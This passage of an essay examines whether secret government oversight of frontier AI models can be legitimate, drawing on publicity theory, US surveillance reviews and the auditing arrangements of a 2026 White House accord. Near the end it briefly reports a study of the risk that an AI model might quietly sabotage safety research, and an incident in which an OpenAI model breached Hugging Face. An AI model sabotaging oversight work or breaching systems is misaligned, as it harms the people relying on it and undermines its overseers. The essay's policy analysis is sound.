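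A success is still a success when nobody can check it, but an incompetent overseer would claim the same success. Majone calls accountability by results one of the main sources of legitimacy for unelected bodies, and he says it requires a strict commitment to specific objectives. Others must be able to compare those objectives with what happened. Preventing a catastrophe is a specific enough objective, but without independent evidence, the only support for the claim of success comes from the overseer, which benefits from being believed.

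The president, or members of Congress with access to the files, could judge whether an intervention was reasonable, but the public would be trusting their judgement rather than seeing a result.

### Limited effects on who gains and who loses

Follesdal and Hix place policies on a scale from efficient to redistributive, rather than drawing a sharp line between the two. Food safety and product standards are near the efficient end, because there are few correct answers once a legislature has settled the standard. Interest rates and competition policy come next. Many rules for the European single market have clear losers, such as domestic producers who face new competition. Spending programmes are at the redistributive end. They accept insulated experts for the most technical decisions, but see no reason to shield a policy from democratic argument when it creates winners and losers.

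An AI overseer's work covers much of this scale. Measuring whether a model can find software flaws is technical, but delaying its release gives competitors time to catch up, and early access gives some partners a head start on everyone else. Even an impartial official has to decide who gets a model first. Good results therefore give the overseer a stronger claim to legitimacy when it reports what a model can do than when it decides who may use it.

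Defenders of insulation also cannot assume that a body closed to the public is closed to lobbies. Moravcsik expects insulation to protect the majority from lobbies. Follesdal and Hix think regulators are highly prone to capture, meaning that they come to serve the companies they regulate, because those companies lobby them so heavily. In the American case, three developers commented on a draft of the framework that the public still cannot read. This arrangement admits organized interests and excludes the scattered majority, the reverse of what Moravcsik was defending. It doesn't prove capture, because testers have to talk to developers, and a government that makes a company withdraw two new models is not being lenient with it.

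### A mandate that can be withdrawn

Majone thinks elected politicians should be able to overrule an independent body, but if this is too easy the body is not really independent, and if it is nearly impossible the body loses legitimacy. He admires the German merger rules, under which the economics minister could allow a merger that the Federal Cartel Office had blocked, but only after getting the opinion of a separate Monopoly Commission. Ministers rarely did so, and when one did, as in the merger of Daimler-Benz with the aerospace company MBB, everyone could see who was responsible.

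Politicians could also change the mandate of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, because a parliamentary majority could amend the 1957 law that made it independent. In 1990, Chancellor Helmut Kohl pushed through monetary union with East Germany over the objections of the bank's president. The treaty that makes the ECB independent can generally be changed only with the consent of every member state. Majone thought the ECB's designers could have made it more accountable. Moravcsik, who defends most EU institutions, considers its structure one of the few departures from national practice that lack a compelling justification. So sympathetic scholars worry about a central bank that politicians can hardly correct, even though the inflation rate is published.

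The American AI framework has the opposite weakness. Any president can revoke an executive order, so the mandate is easy to withdraw. It may be too easy for Majone's purposes, since a president could also weaken the mandate to please a developer. A company's internal safety board is worse off, because the company, not the public, can disband it. An outside auditor has a similar problem if the developer pays for the audit and can hire someone else next time. In both cases, the company being overseen can withdraw the overseer's mandate.

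The power to withdraw an AI overseer's mandate is of little use to voters who do not know when to use it. They may see no sign that the overseer has become careless until someone dies as a result.

Follesdal and Hix would not be satisfied even if an overseer had an excellent, fully proven record. They argue that people also need a reason to expect good results in future, and that benevolent rulers who answer to nobody cannot guarantee benevolent successors. The staff who caught a dangerous model this year may leave, and a new president may appoint a director who cares less about the work, but the public could not learn of these changes from past results.

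Majone answers this kind of worry with a procedural duty to give reasons. He calls it the simplest and most effective way to make regulators more accountable, because it gives courts, critics and the public something to examine. An AI overseer could meet part of that duty by announcing that a model had given too much help with hacking and that the developer had fixed the fault, without describing the fault. But someone has to decide which reasons are too dangerous to publish, and in the United States that decision now belongs to the administration whose actions the reasons would explain.

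## The view that the public must approve the rules of secrecy

An administration that decides alone which of its reasons are too dangerous to publish is judging its own case. It may argue that secrecy makes its oversight more effective and that effective oversight justifies the secrecy. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because the administration is also hiding the evidence that secrecy helps. So even someone who cares only about results needs another way to decide how much an overseer may hide.

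Another objection applies even to a very good overseer. Suppose historians open its archive in fifty years and find that it was right nearly every time. Until then, a developer has to hold back a product, and a hospital has to wait for a tool that could have helped its patients, without being told why. The overseer has a justification for its power but has not justified that power to the people living under it, and those who think the public must approve the rules of secrecy believe that a right to rule requires both.

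Fully justifying a secret would give it away, so philosophers who write about publicity have tried to work out how officials could justify secrets without revealing them.

### Which secrets could survive publicity

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle someone acts on. In one of his examples, a large state acts on the principle that it may annex a smaller one that divides its territory. If it announced this principle, other small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the principle is unjust.

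The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes the publicity test as hypothetical and negative. It is hypothetical because officials ask whether an ideal, rational public could know their principle and do not have to announce it. It is negative because a principle that passes may still be wrong for some other reason.

The test can wrongly condemn ordinary police work. If the police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the suspects would hide and the raid would fail, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The police could still announce the more general principle that they may sometimes raid without warning. As the legal philosopher David Luban pointed out, the test's result depends on how generally one states the principle. An AI overseer could not announce its test questions without spoiling them, but it could announce that it hides questions a developer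 might train a model to beat. It could also announce that it hides whatever national security requires, but that principle would cover almost anything.

Luban also suggested that whether a policy's failure under publicity should count against it depends on why the policy would fail. Officials might hide the names of companies with early access to a model because thieves would target those companies. Thieves have no good moral reason to interfere, so their interference does not count against the policy. But if officials hid the names because rivals would rightly object to favouritism, the need for secrecy would be a sign of injustice.

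Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view to Kant. He thought an act could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. An overseer that followed him might hide both its tests and the fact that it had any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with an agency that refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists. Such a refusal can be acceptable if people have publicly discussed the permitted grounds for it and there are procedural checks on its use. Citizens then know that the state keeps such secrets and roughly why.

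John Rawls held that the rules of a society must be public. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described an institution as a public system of rules, in which the people taking part know what the rules demand of them and of everyone else. They can then plan around the rules and object to them. Such a system can still contain secrets. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, people can know the rules without knowing the bids. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls added that on the most basic political questions, officials should give reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept, and should rely on science only where it is not controversial. If AI oversight is one of those questions, the requirement about science is hard to meet, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

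Kant's public is imaginary, so officials will often assume that it agrees with them. Sissela Bok argues in *Lying* (1978) that people who deceive others are poor judges of their own excuses, and that a democratic government may use only deceptive practices that citizens can openly debate and consent to in advance. Unmarked police cars are an example. Drivers know that the police use them and can vote for candidates who would end the practice, but they don't know which cars are police cars.

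### Public approval for a secret test

The political theorist Dennis Thompson turned this idea into a general rule for government secrecy. Some policies that a democracy has good reason to want would fail if officials made them public. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) argued that a democracy may keep such a policy secret only if it actually justified the secrecy in a process that was not itself secret. It is not enough that the public would have agreed if asked.

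A government that wants a secret benchmark for hacking skill, for example, would first tell the public that the benchmark exists and what it is for. It would then list the parts it wants to hide and explain how publishing each one would defeat the benchmark's purpose. The danger of developers gaming the test is a good reason for hiding the questions, but not for hiding the kinds of skill the benchmark measures, the number of models tested or the law that permits the testing.

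The government would next propose a rule narrow enough to forbid some secrets. The rule might keep test questions secret while the test is in use and for two years afterwards, and make everything else public unless officials can show a specific danger. A legislature would debate the proposal, hear from its opponents and be free to reject it. If it approved the rule, it would set a date to vote again, because a reason for secrecy can expire when testers change the questions or rival models catch up.

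The American benchmark meets part of this standard. President Trump's published order classifies the benchmarking process, so people know that a secret test exists and roughly what it measures. The framework for reviewing models does worse, because the order does not say that the framework would be secret. Officials told only a few companies, after the framework was written. Congress did not vote on what the government could hide in either case.

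A defender could answer that Americans approved the secrecy by electing the president, who lawfully controls classification. But voters choose a president based on hundreds of issues, so any approval of secrecy their vote implies is general enough to permit almost anything. Trump's election is also an odd one to rely on, because he campaigned on repealing President Biden's order on AI, which he said hindered innovation, and probably few of his voters expected him to begin secret reviews of new models.

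A better defence starts from the content-independent reasons that Buchanan and Keohane describe. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* also considers secret government in terms of these reasons. If a ruling can bind people who think it mistaken, it might also bind people who cannot see its basis. This seems right for individual rulings. But content-independent reasons come from the source of a ruling, so people need to know who made it, under what power and within what limits, all of which Thompson's rule would make public.

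### The groups asking for the rules

The coalition letter of September 2026 is close to Thompson's position. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the coalition, and the signers ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Free Press. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that they argued officials have a "fundamental responsibility" to disclose the parameters of their pre-release reviews. They also wanted Congress involved, and warned that secrecy could entrench the largest developers while leaving open-source companies uninformed.

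Publishing the parameters would let people argue about them but not vote on them. The groups gave two reasons for wanting publication: a lack of accountability is inconsistent with democratic values, and it would probably reduce public trust. Only the first reason is about legitimacy itself. The second is a prediction about perceived legitimacy, and it could be false without weakening the first.

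A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a group of organizations that again included Public Citizen went much further, asking the Senate for mandatory safety standards written by the government and independent audits of advanced models. The two letters complement each other, since being able to read the review framework would give people little protection if it required nothing of developers.

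In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner worries that a president could use the secret process to reward friends and punish enemies. He imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release.

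Conner presents these only as possibilities, and he works for a progressive think tank that opposes Trump. He has firmer evidence of a motive for retaliation. Since February, the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". When the Commerce Department suspended two of Anthropic's models in June, outsiders could explain it as a response to a real danger or as further retaliation. Conner acknowledges that the suspension may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

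Secrecy also hurts an administration that acts fairly, which cannot show that it did. This argument doesn't depend on one's opinion of Trump, because whoever writes the rules for an overseer has to expect that people they distrust will one day run it. Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and then pass a law that might let a president restrict a model temporarily. The law would require disclosure and court review of any restriction, and might also let Congress overrule it.

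### What the government could publish safely

The most detailed proposal for what to disclose is *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), by Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified, but she objects that officials have kept their own discretion secret along with the dangerous material.

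| Question | What De Mooy thinks the rules should include |
|---|---|
| **What makes a model covered?** | The kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director decides |
| **How long can a review last?** | A maximum period, release by default when it ends, and a fixed list of possible decisions |
| **Who gets early access?** | Criteria for choosing the organizations, of which there were about a hundred in August |
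| **What can a developer do about a wrong decision?** | A written explanation with narrow redactions, and an appeal to a different authority |
| **What will the public learn, and when?** | Yearly counts of reviews with their length and outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction |

She cites export controls as a precedent. For decades, the American government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels at which its controls applied, but kept its methods of assessment classified. A company could tell whether the rules covered its product without learning how officials would examine it.

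For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by secret tests. She acknowledges that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Developers can stay just under a limit, more efficient methods make the limit outdated, and further training can add skills without crossing it. A published limit would therefore miss some dangerous models, and officials would need a way to call in models below it for review. She also notes that reviewing models one at a time does not cover the risks from many AI agents working together.

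Most of the items in the table would not help an attacker. Neither yearly totals nor a time limit would reveal a weakness in any model. Giving prompt notice of a restriction is riskier, because thieves could learn from it that a company is holding something worth stealing. The government could delay the notice until the developer had secured the model, as long as the rules limited the delay.

Release by default carries a different risk. A dangerous model could be released if the review runs out of time because the testers are understaffed or the model is unusually hard to understand. De Mooy would let officials extend a restriction by naming a legal power and stating their grounds. Making the government justify the extension protects developers from idle or hostile officials, but it protects the public less well when the evidence is still unclear at the deadline and the harm could be enormous.

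Disclosure duties also need consequences, because an agency can fail to report. De Mooy would require an agency that does so to notify an inspector general or Congress. If it kept failing to report, its authority would lapse or Congress would have to renew it.

### What the bills in Congress would do

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would give AI oversight a basis in law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

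Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations to examine models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. CAISI, which stopped publishing its test results in June, could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

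On Thompson's account, the United States lacks an open vote on whether the government should have such powers, and passing any of these bills would provide one. But Congress could create an overseer in public and still leave it free to decide what to hide. A bill meets Thompson's standard only if it also specifies which kinds of information the regulator may withhold, for how long and on what grounds. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers the three bills would give the government, and these limits on secrecy matter more when the power to block models is stronger.

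The earlier version of the FRONTIER Act gives some idea of what could become public. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers' duties depended on their size and included transparency reports, published safety frameworks and yearly audits.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have written the detailed rules through notice and comment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An agency using this procedure publishes a draft rule, lets anyone object, and must answer the significant objections before the rule takes effect. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to write rules on what a developer's safety framework must contain and how verification organizations get their licences.

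This comes close to second-order publicity, since critics could contest the rules of oversight before anyone applied them. But the duties to publish fell on developers, and people can learn little from a company's account of its own precautions about whether the overseer did its job. Trahan has since revised the bill, so some of the July provisions may have changed. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of a new summary on 19 November, with the full text still to follow.

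### How much public approval can excuse

If the United States adopted all of De Mooy's proposals, a citizen could read, for example, that the overseer reviewed 40 models last year, typically took 22 days per model, cleared 34, attached conditions to five and restricted one. She could tell from these figures that the overseer was active and kept to its time limit, but not whether its tests can recognize a dangerous model, because an overseer with worthless tests could publish the same figures.

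The public could still detect some failures from the figures. If ten frontier models came out in a year and the overseer reviewed two, people could ask about the other eight. They could also see if a review had lasted ninety days under a thirty-day limit. Yearly totals are less useful against favouritism, because a total of three restrictions does not show whether they fell on three companies or all on one that had annoyed the president. To address Conner's worry, the government would have to name the companies, at least after a delay. An overseer that knew people were watching its totals might also occasionally restrict a harmless model to look vigilant.

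Defenders of the view can reply that they want public rules because such rules make an overseer more legitimate, not because they prove that it prevents harm. Public rules provide input legitimacy by giving people a say in what an overseer may do to them and hide from them, and throughput legitimacy by making the process open to challenge. Both matter even when results are good, and they matter more when the public cannot see the results.

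The reply is sound, but it leaves open how bad the hidden results could be before public approval stopped mattering. Rawls's example of a criminal trial is helpful here, though he used it for a different purpose. A trial has a correct result, which is that the court convicts the guilty and nobody else, but no procedure can guarantee it. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. A verdict can have authority even though courts sometimes make mistakes, but it would have none if the court decided cases by tossing a coin, even if the legislature had approved that method after a long and open debate.

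The same limit applies to AI oversight, which also has a correct result that no procedure guarantees. An overseer whose tests pick out dangerous models no better than chance imposes its delays at random, and public approval cannot excuse that. Scharpf likewise holds that input legitimacy cannot fully replace output legitimacy, and Schmidt holds that even the best process cannot make up for bad results.

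Above that minimum, the public may reasonably choose an overseer that is less effective but easier to check, and officials have no special right to make that choice for everyone else. Suppose a completely secret test would catch 19 of every 20 dangerous models. If the agency published its scoring method, developers could exploit it and the test would catch only 17, but universities could find the agency's mistakes. Missing two more dangerous models in every 20 is a serious loss, and a legislature could reasonably reject publication for that reason. It could also reasonably choose publication if it feared that a secret test would get worse over the years without anyone noticing.

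Unknown performance is easier to excuse than poor performance, at least for a while. No new overseer has a record, so a legislature that required one could never create an overseer. But the legislature's approval covers only the risk it knew it was taking. If officials say that nobody yet knows how well the tests work, and the legislature agrees to try them for two years, it has accepted that uncertainty. If officials promise a success rate of 19 in 20 when their own trials suggest 8 in 20, the approval does not cover the overseer the legislature actually gets. Uncertainty also stops being an excuse if the agency makes no serious attempt during the two years to find out how well the tests work.

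The view's greater weakness is that the people approving the rules depend on the agency for the facts. When the House of Representatives considered the Central Intelligence Agency Act in 1949, the responsible committee told members that it could not fully explain the bill because much of the information was highly confidential. The members voted in public on provisions that most of them could not properly assess.

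Officials can also keep the meaning of a public rule secret. Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2001 to let investigators demand business records. In 2006, a secret court accepted the government's argument that the law allowed it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Citizens could read the law, but most learned of that interpretation only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked it. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorized the programme.

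An AI overseer could secretly broaden the meaning of a word like "dangerous" or "covered". For example, voters could approve a rule that lets it hide dangerous test results, and it could then treat every embarrassing result as dangerous. Voters would find out only if someone who could see the hidden results, and did not answer to the overseer, was free to tell them.

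## The view that cleared reviewers can vouch for hidden results

Senator Ron Wyden knew about the secret interpretation of Section 215 years before Snowden leaked it, because he sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In May 2011 he told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out how their government was reading the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules prevented him from explaining the interpretation, so voters could do very little with his warning.

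A cleared reviewer, unlike Wyden, is allowed to tell the public what the secret records show. On this view, the public doesn't need to see an overseer's results if someone it has reason to trust sees them and reports honestly. Shareholders already rely on auditors in this way, and the car buyer in Buchanan and Keohane's example relies on a mechanic. Second-order publicity lets people decide what an overseer may hide, and a cleared reviewer can then tell them whether the hidden work is any good.

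### What the reviewer needs

Reviewers need full access, including the freedom to choose which files to read, because an overseer that picks the files will tend to pick its successes. They need to be independent, so that neither the overseer nor the companies can fire them, cut their pay or offer them a better job in return for a favorable report. They also need to be competent enough to notice when a test is badly designed or an official's explanation makes no sense.

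A reviewer must also be free to publish a negative verdict. The overseer may reasonably check a draft for details that would help an attacker, but if it can also remove criticism, a favourable report is no evidence that the overseer is doing well. Finally, people need evidence that the reviewer uses this freedom, and the best evidence is a record of publishing unwelcome findings.

These requirements conflict. The people most competent to judge a secret agency's work have often worked there, which makes them less independent. The more a reviewer sees, the more of the reviewer's report the agency can claim is too sensitive to publish.

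### The fifty-four events

American surveillance is the best-documented test of this view. After Snowden's leaks in June 2013, General Keith Alexander, the NSA director, said the agency's surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist events around the world. He was defending two programmes at once. Under Section 215, the NSA collected records of who had phoned whom in the United States, and when, but not what they said. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it collects the emails and calls of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies.

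The number soon looked less impressive. The officials counted 42 of the 54 as plots and the other 12 as support for terrorists, such as sending money. Only 13 had any connection to the United States, and the officials said the telephone records had contributed to 12 of those. Alexander conceded in October, under questioning from Senator Patrick Leahy, that not all 54 were plots. But nobody outside the government could tell how much either programme had contributed to any of them.

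The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could find out. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* describes it as an independent agency with a full-time chairman and four part-time members, all appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Free Government Information, a librarians' website, reports that thirteen senators asked the Board to investigate both programmes and write an unclassified report that the public could debate.

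The Board examined the 12 cases and asked whether each investigation would have ended differently without the telephone records. It listed seven ways the records could help, from uncovering an unknown plot to confirming something investigators already knew. In January 2014, after classified briefings and a review of classified documents, it reported that it found no case involving a threat to the United States where the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations* quotes the finding. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

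Three of the five members concluded that the programme was illegal and should end. Rachel Brand, one of the two who disagreed, objected that a preventive programme's value cannot depend only on whether it has already stopped an attack. She had a point, and it applies even more to an AI overseer, which might do nothing useful for ten years and then stop the one model that mattered. But the Board's finding still refuted the officials' claim that the programme was already producing successes.

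The Board judged Section 702 much more favourably. Its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (July 2014) described about 20 cases in which the programme had supported an existing counterterrorism investigation and about 30 in which it had first led the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. The members unanimously found the information "valuable and effective", as quoted in ASIS International's *Oversight Board Finds Section 702 Program Constitutional* (2014). They found no evidence of intentional abuse but were concerned about how officials searched the data for information on Americans.

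The public therefore learned, without seeing the files, that Section 702 had produced most of the successes officials had credited to the two programmes together. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records but kept Section 702.

Two findings give good reason to think the Board was right about the telephone records. The New America Foundation, a think tank, studied 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism offences since 2001, using mostly public records. It found that the telephone programme had helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of the cases. Its figure for Section 702 was also low, at 4.4 per cent, but most of the Section 702 cases that the Board counted took place entirely abroad, so American court records would not show them. In 2020 a federal appeals court read the classified record in the taxi driver's case and said that if officials' public statements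 had given the impression that the telephone records were important to the investigation, that impression was inconsistent with the classified record.

The Board's independence proved fragile. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. The Board could no longer issue a formal report on Section 702, which was due to expire in fifteen months. A federal judge ruled two of the removals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. A reviewer with full access and an excellent record can still lose its power to report when a president dismisses its members.

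### The British review of bulk powers

Britain ran a similar test in 2016, when Parliament was considering the Investigatory Powers Bill. The bill covered four "bulk" powers, which let the intelligence agencies intercept communications, acquire records of them, hold large sets of personal data and hack equipment on a large scale. The government had published a case for these powers, and the opposition wanted someone to check it.

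The job went to David Anderson, a barrister who was the government's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The previous year he had called the existing surveillance law "undemocratic, unnecessary and – in the long run – intolerable", so he had shown that he would criticize the government. Ministers let him choose his own team, according to the UK government's *Review of bulk powers published*. He picked a technical expert, an investigator and a lawyer, all with security clearance. The technical expert had been a director at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency whose powers he was now reviewing. That experience helped him judge GCHQ's claims, but it also gave critics a reason to distrust him.

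*Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) concluded that there was a proven operational case for three of the powers. It found a distinct case for large-scale hacking that was "not yet proven", since the agencies had not yet used the power. Over two months, the review team studied about 60 detailed case studies from the three intelligence agencies, read the underlying intelligence reports and internal documents, and questioned about 85 officials, including on whether other methods could have produced the same results. In one case, which Professional Security summarizes, GCHQ used bulk interception to find malware that a foreign criminal gang had placed on an important British computer network, and police made arrests.

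Anderson had the freedom to publish that a reviewer needs. His report as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), records that the government released it without changes, redactions or a secret annex. The evidence deserves more caution because the agencies selected the case studies. Sixty chosen successes can show that a power is sometimes useful, but not how often it fails or wastes investigators' time. Reading internal documents and questioning officials reduced this problem but did not remove it.

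His terms of reference also limited his verdict. Ministers asked him whether the powers worked and whether something else would have worked as well, but not whether the powers were proportionate or the safeguards adequate. The civil liberties group Liberty (2016), which had campaigned for a review, gave this one only a cautious welcome. A reviewer can answer a narrow question honestly and still mislead people who think the question was broader. For example, an AI reviewer's finding that an overseer's hacking tests are sound does not cover biological weapons, or whether officials gave early access to their friends.

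### Who reviews the reviewer

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that any of this can satisfy citizens. His *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) considers whether judges, legislators or other watchdogs could stop a president from abusing secrecy. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security because they lack the expertise to contradict them. Legislators can see more, but they have to do much of their work in secret, so voters cannot tell whether they asked hard questions, missed the point or came to sympathize with the agency. Appointing somebody to watch the legislators doesn't solve this, because citizens would then have to judge that person's secret work. Sagar concludes that a democracy ends up relying partly on leaks to the press, which is also a problem because leakers are unelected.

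The history of Section 215 supports him. The intelligence committees and the secret court knew about the telephone programme for years, but voters could not judge how well they were reviewing it. The Oversight Board judged the programme only after the leaks, when much of the material was already public.

One reply is that a reviewer's published verdicts are evidence about the reviewer. A captured reviewer has little reason to condemn the body it reviews. The Oversight Board condemned one programme and praised another within six months, roughly as an honest reviewer would if the first was useless and the second useful.

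A simple calculation shows how much such a record could be worth. Suppose people think an overseer is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that an honest reviewer would approve 90 per cent of good overseers and 20 per cent of bad ones, while a captured reviewer would approve 95 per cent of either kind. Approval then raises the chance that the overseer is good from 50 to 82 per cent if people are certain that the reviewer is honest, but only to 62 per cent if they think it is as likely to be captured as honest.

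Suppose the same reviewer has previously condemned another body that was also equally likely to be good or bad. An honest reviewer would condemn such a body 45 per cent of the time and a captured one 5 per cent, so people should be 90 per cent confident that the reviewer is honest. Its approval of the new overseer then raises the chance that the overseer is good to 77 per cent. One negative verdict has restored most of the value that the reviewer's approval lost because people suspected it was captured. Condemnation is also easier to believe than approval. If the reviewer condemned an overseer, even people who thought it was as likely to be captured as honest should put the chance that the overseer was good at only 15 per cent.

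The calculation assumes that a captured reviewer criticizes at random, but a clever one would criticize something its patron could do without. Someone suspicious of the Oversight Board could say that it did this when it criticized the telephone programme in its January report. By then the programme was deeply unpopular, a separate group of presidential advisers had found it inessential, and President Obama had announced that he would end it in its existing form. The Board praised Section 702, which mattered far more to the NSA and which the agency credited with a role in 53 of the 54 events.

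The suspicion is hard to rule out from the verdicts alone, but other evidence counts against it. The Board gave officials its report before Obama's announcement, so it was not simply following him. The White House rejected the Board's conclusion that the programme was illegal, as the title of Dice's *White House Rejects Agency's Slam of NSA Snooping* (2014) suggests, which would be odd if the Board were simply serving the White House. The members also published their disagreements with each other. A negative verdict is stronger evidence of a reviewer's independence when the reviewer loses something by giving it. The Board lost some goodwill over this one but kept its access, since it finished the Section 702 report that summer.

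Mixed verdicts are not evidence of competence, however, since a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would also produce them. To judge a reviewer's competence, people need to compare some of its verdicts with evidence it did not supply, as the court records and the appeals court's ruling allowed them to do with the telephone programme. Sagar is right that citizens cannot watch a secret reviewer at work, but they can sometimes check its verdicts. If those verdicts hold up, citizens should trust the reviewer more on questions they cannot check.

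This reply assumes that the reviewer has had time to issue several verdicts. A new reviewer has no record, and a reviewer that examines a single overseer once a year would take a long time to build one. An AI overseer could speed this up by letting its reviewer publish verdicts on small matters that journalists and developers could check for themselves, such as whether officials met their deadlines.

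### The auditors that the companies will hire

The NSA's secret benchmark has no reviewer like the Oversight Board. The Board could not easily review the benchmark, because its statute directs it to government actions against terrorism. Instead, the administration has asked AI companies to arrange outside checks on themselves.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. A committee of independent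 board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House has announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

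Two other arrangements come closer to cleared review. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a review of a company's confidential account of the risks from its model. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, publicly confirmed an encryption discovery whose details remain secret.

| Reviewer | What it sees | Who chooses it | Who pays it | What it can publish |
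|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditors under the accord** | The accord leaves this open | The company under audit | The company under audit | The accord sends their findings to the company's board and does not require publication |
| **METR, on Anthropic's 2025 risk report** | The report without its redactions | Anthropic | METR's donors | Its overall judgement and its disagreements with the company |
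| **National Cyber Security Centre, on encryption** | A briefing from the US government | The US government chose to brief it | The British government | That the discovery is real, but not which algorithms it affects |

The accord's auditors are cleared reviewers only if the companies let them report to the public. An auditor who reports only to the board could still make models safer, because the board may act on a bad report. But outsiders would gain no evidence about how well the company's safeguards work.

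The accord also leaves the auditor's independence undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise even if one hired a demanding auditor and the other a friendly one. She also worries about firms that assess controls they helped to design, and about narrow reports that customers mistake for a general endorsement. She runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but anyone can see the gap she describes.

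An experiment in India shows how much it can matter who hires the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and a colleague studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

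The researchers changed several things at once, so the method of payment may not account for the whole effect. AI audits are also harder to repeat than measurements of chimney smoke. Even so, the six companies could copy most of the design by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Under the current accord, an auditor may lose its client for publishing or even writing a harsh report, which is the situation that produced false readings in Gujarat.

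### METR and the unredacted report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, for example by quietly undermining safety research. Anthropic removed some sensitive passages from the public version but gave METR the full text. METR then published its own review, agreeing that the risk was very low but disagreeing with parts of Anthropic's reasoning.

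This comes close to fitting the view. Readers could not see the missing passages, but a reviewer who had read them told readers it accepted the overall conclusion. METR also had less reason to be lenient than a hired auditor would. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports METR's statement that it takes no funding from frontier developers, although companies have given it free access to their models.

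But METR had narrower access than the Oversight Board. It read a report that Anthropic had written and depended on Anthropic for most of the facts in it, so it could judge the logic of the argument better than the completeness of the evidence. Anthropic had also invited the review and could decline to invite another. And METR criticized the reasoning but did not come close to rejecting the conclusion, so the review is weaker evidence of METR's independence than the January 2014 report is of the Board's.

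Critics have also questioned METR's personal ties. METR investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. More generally, some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the companies.

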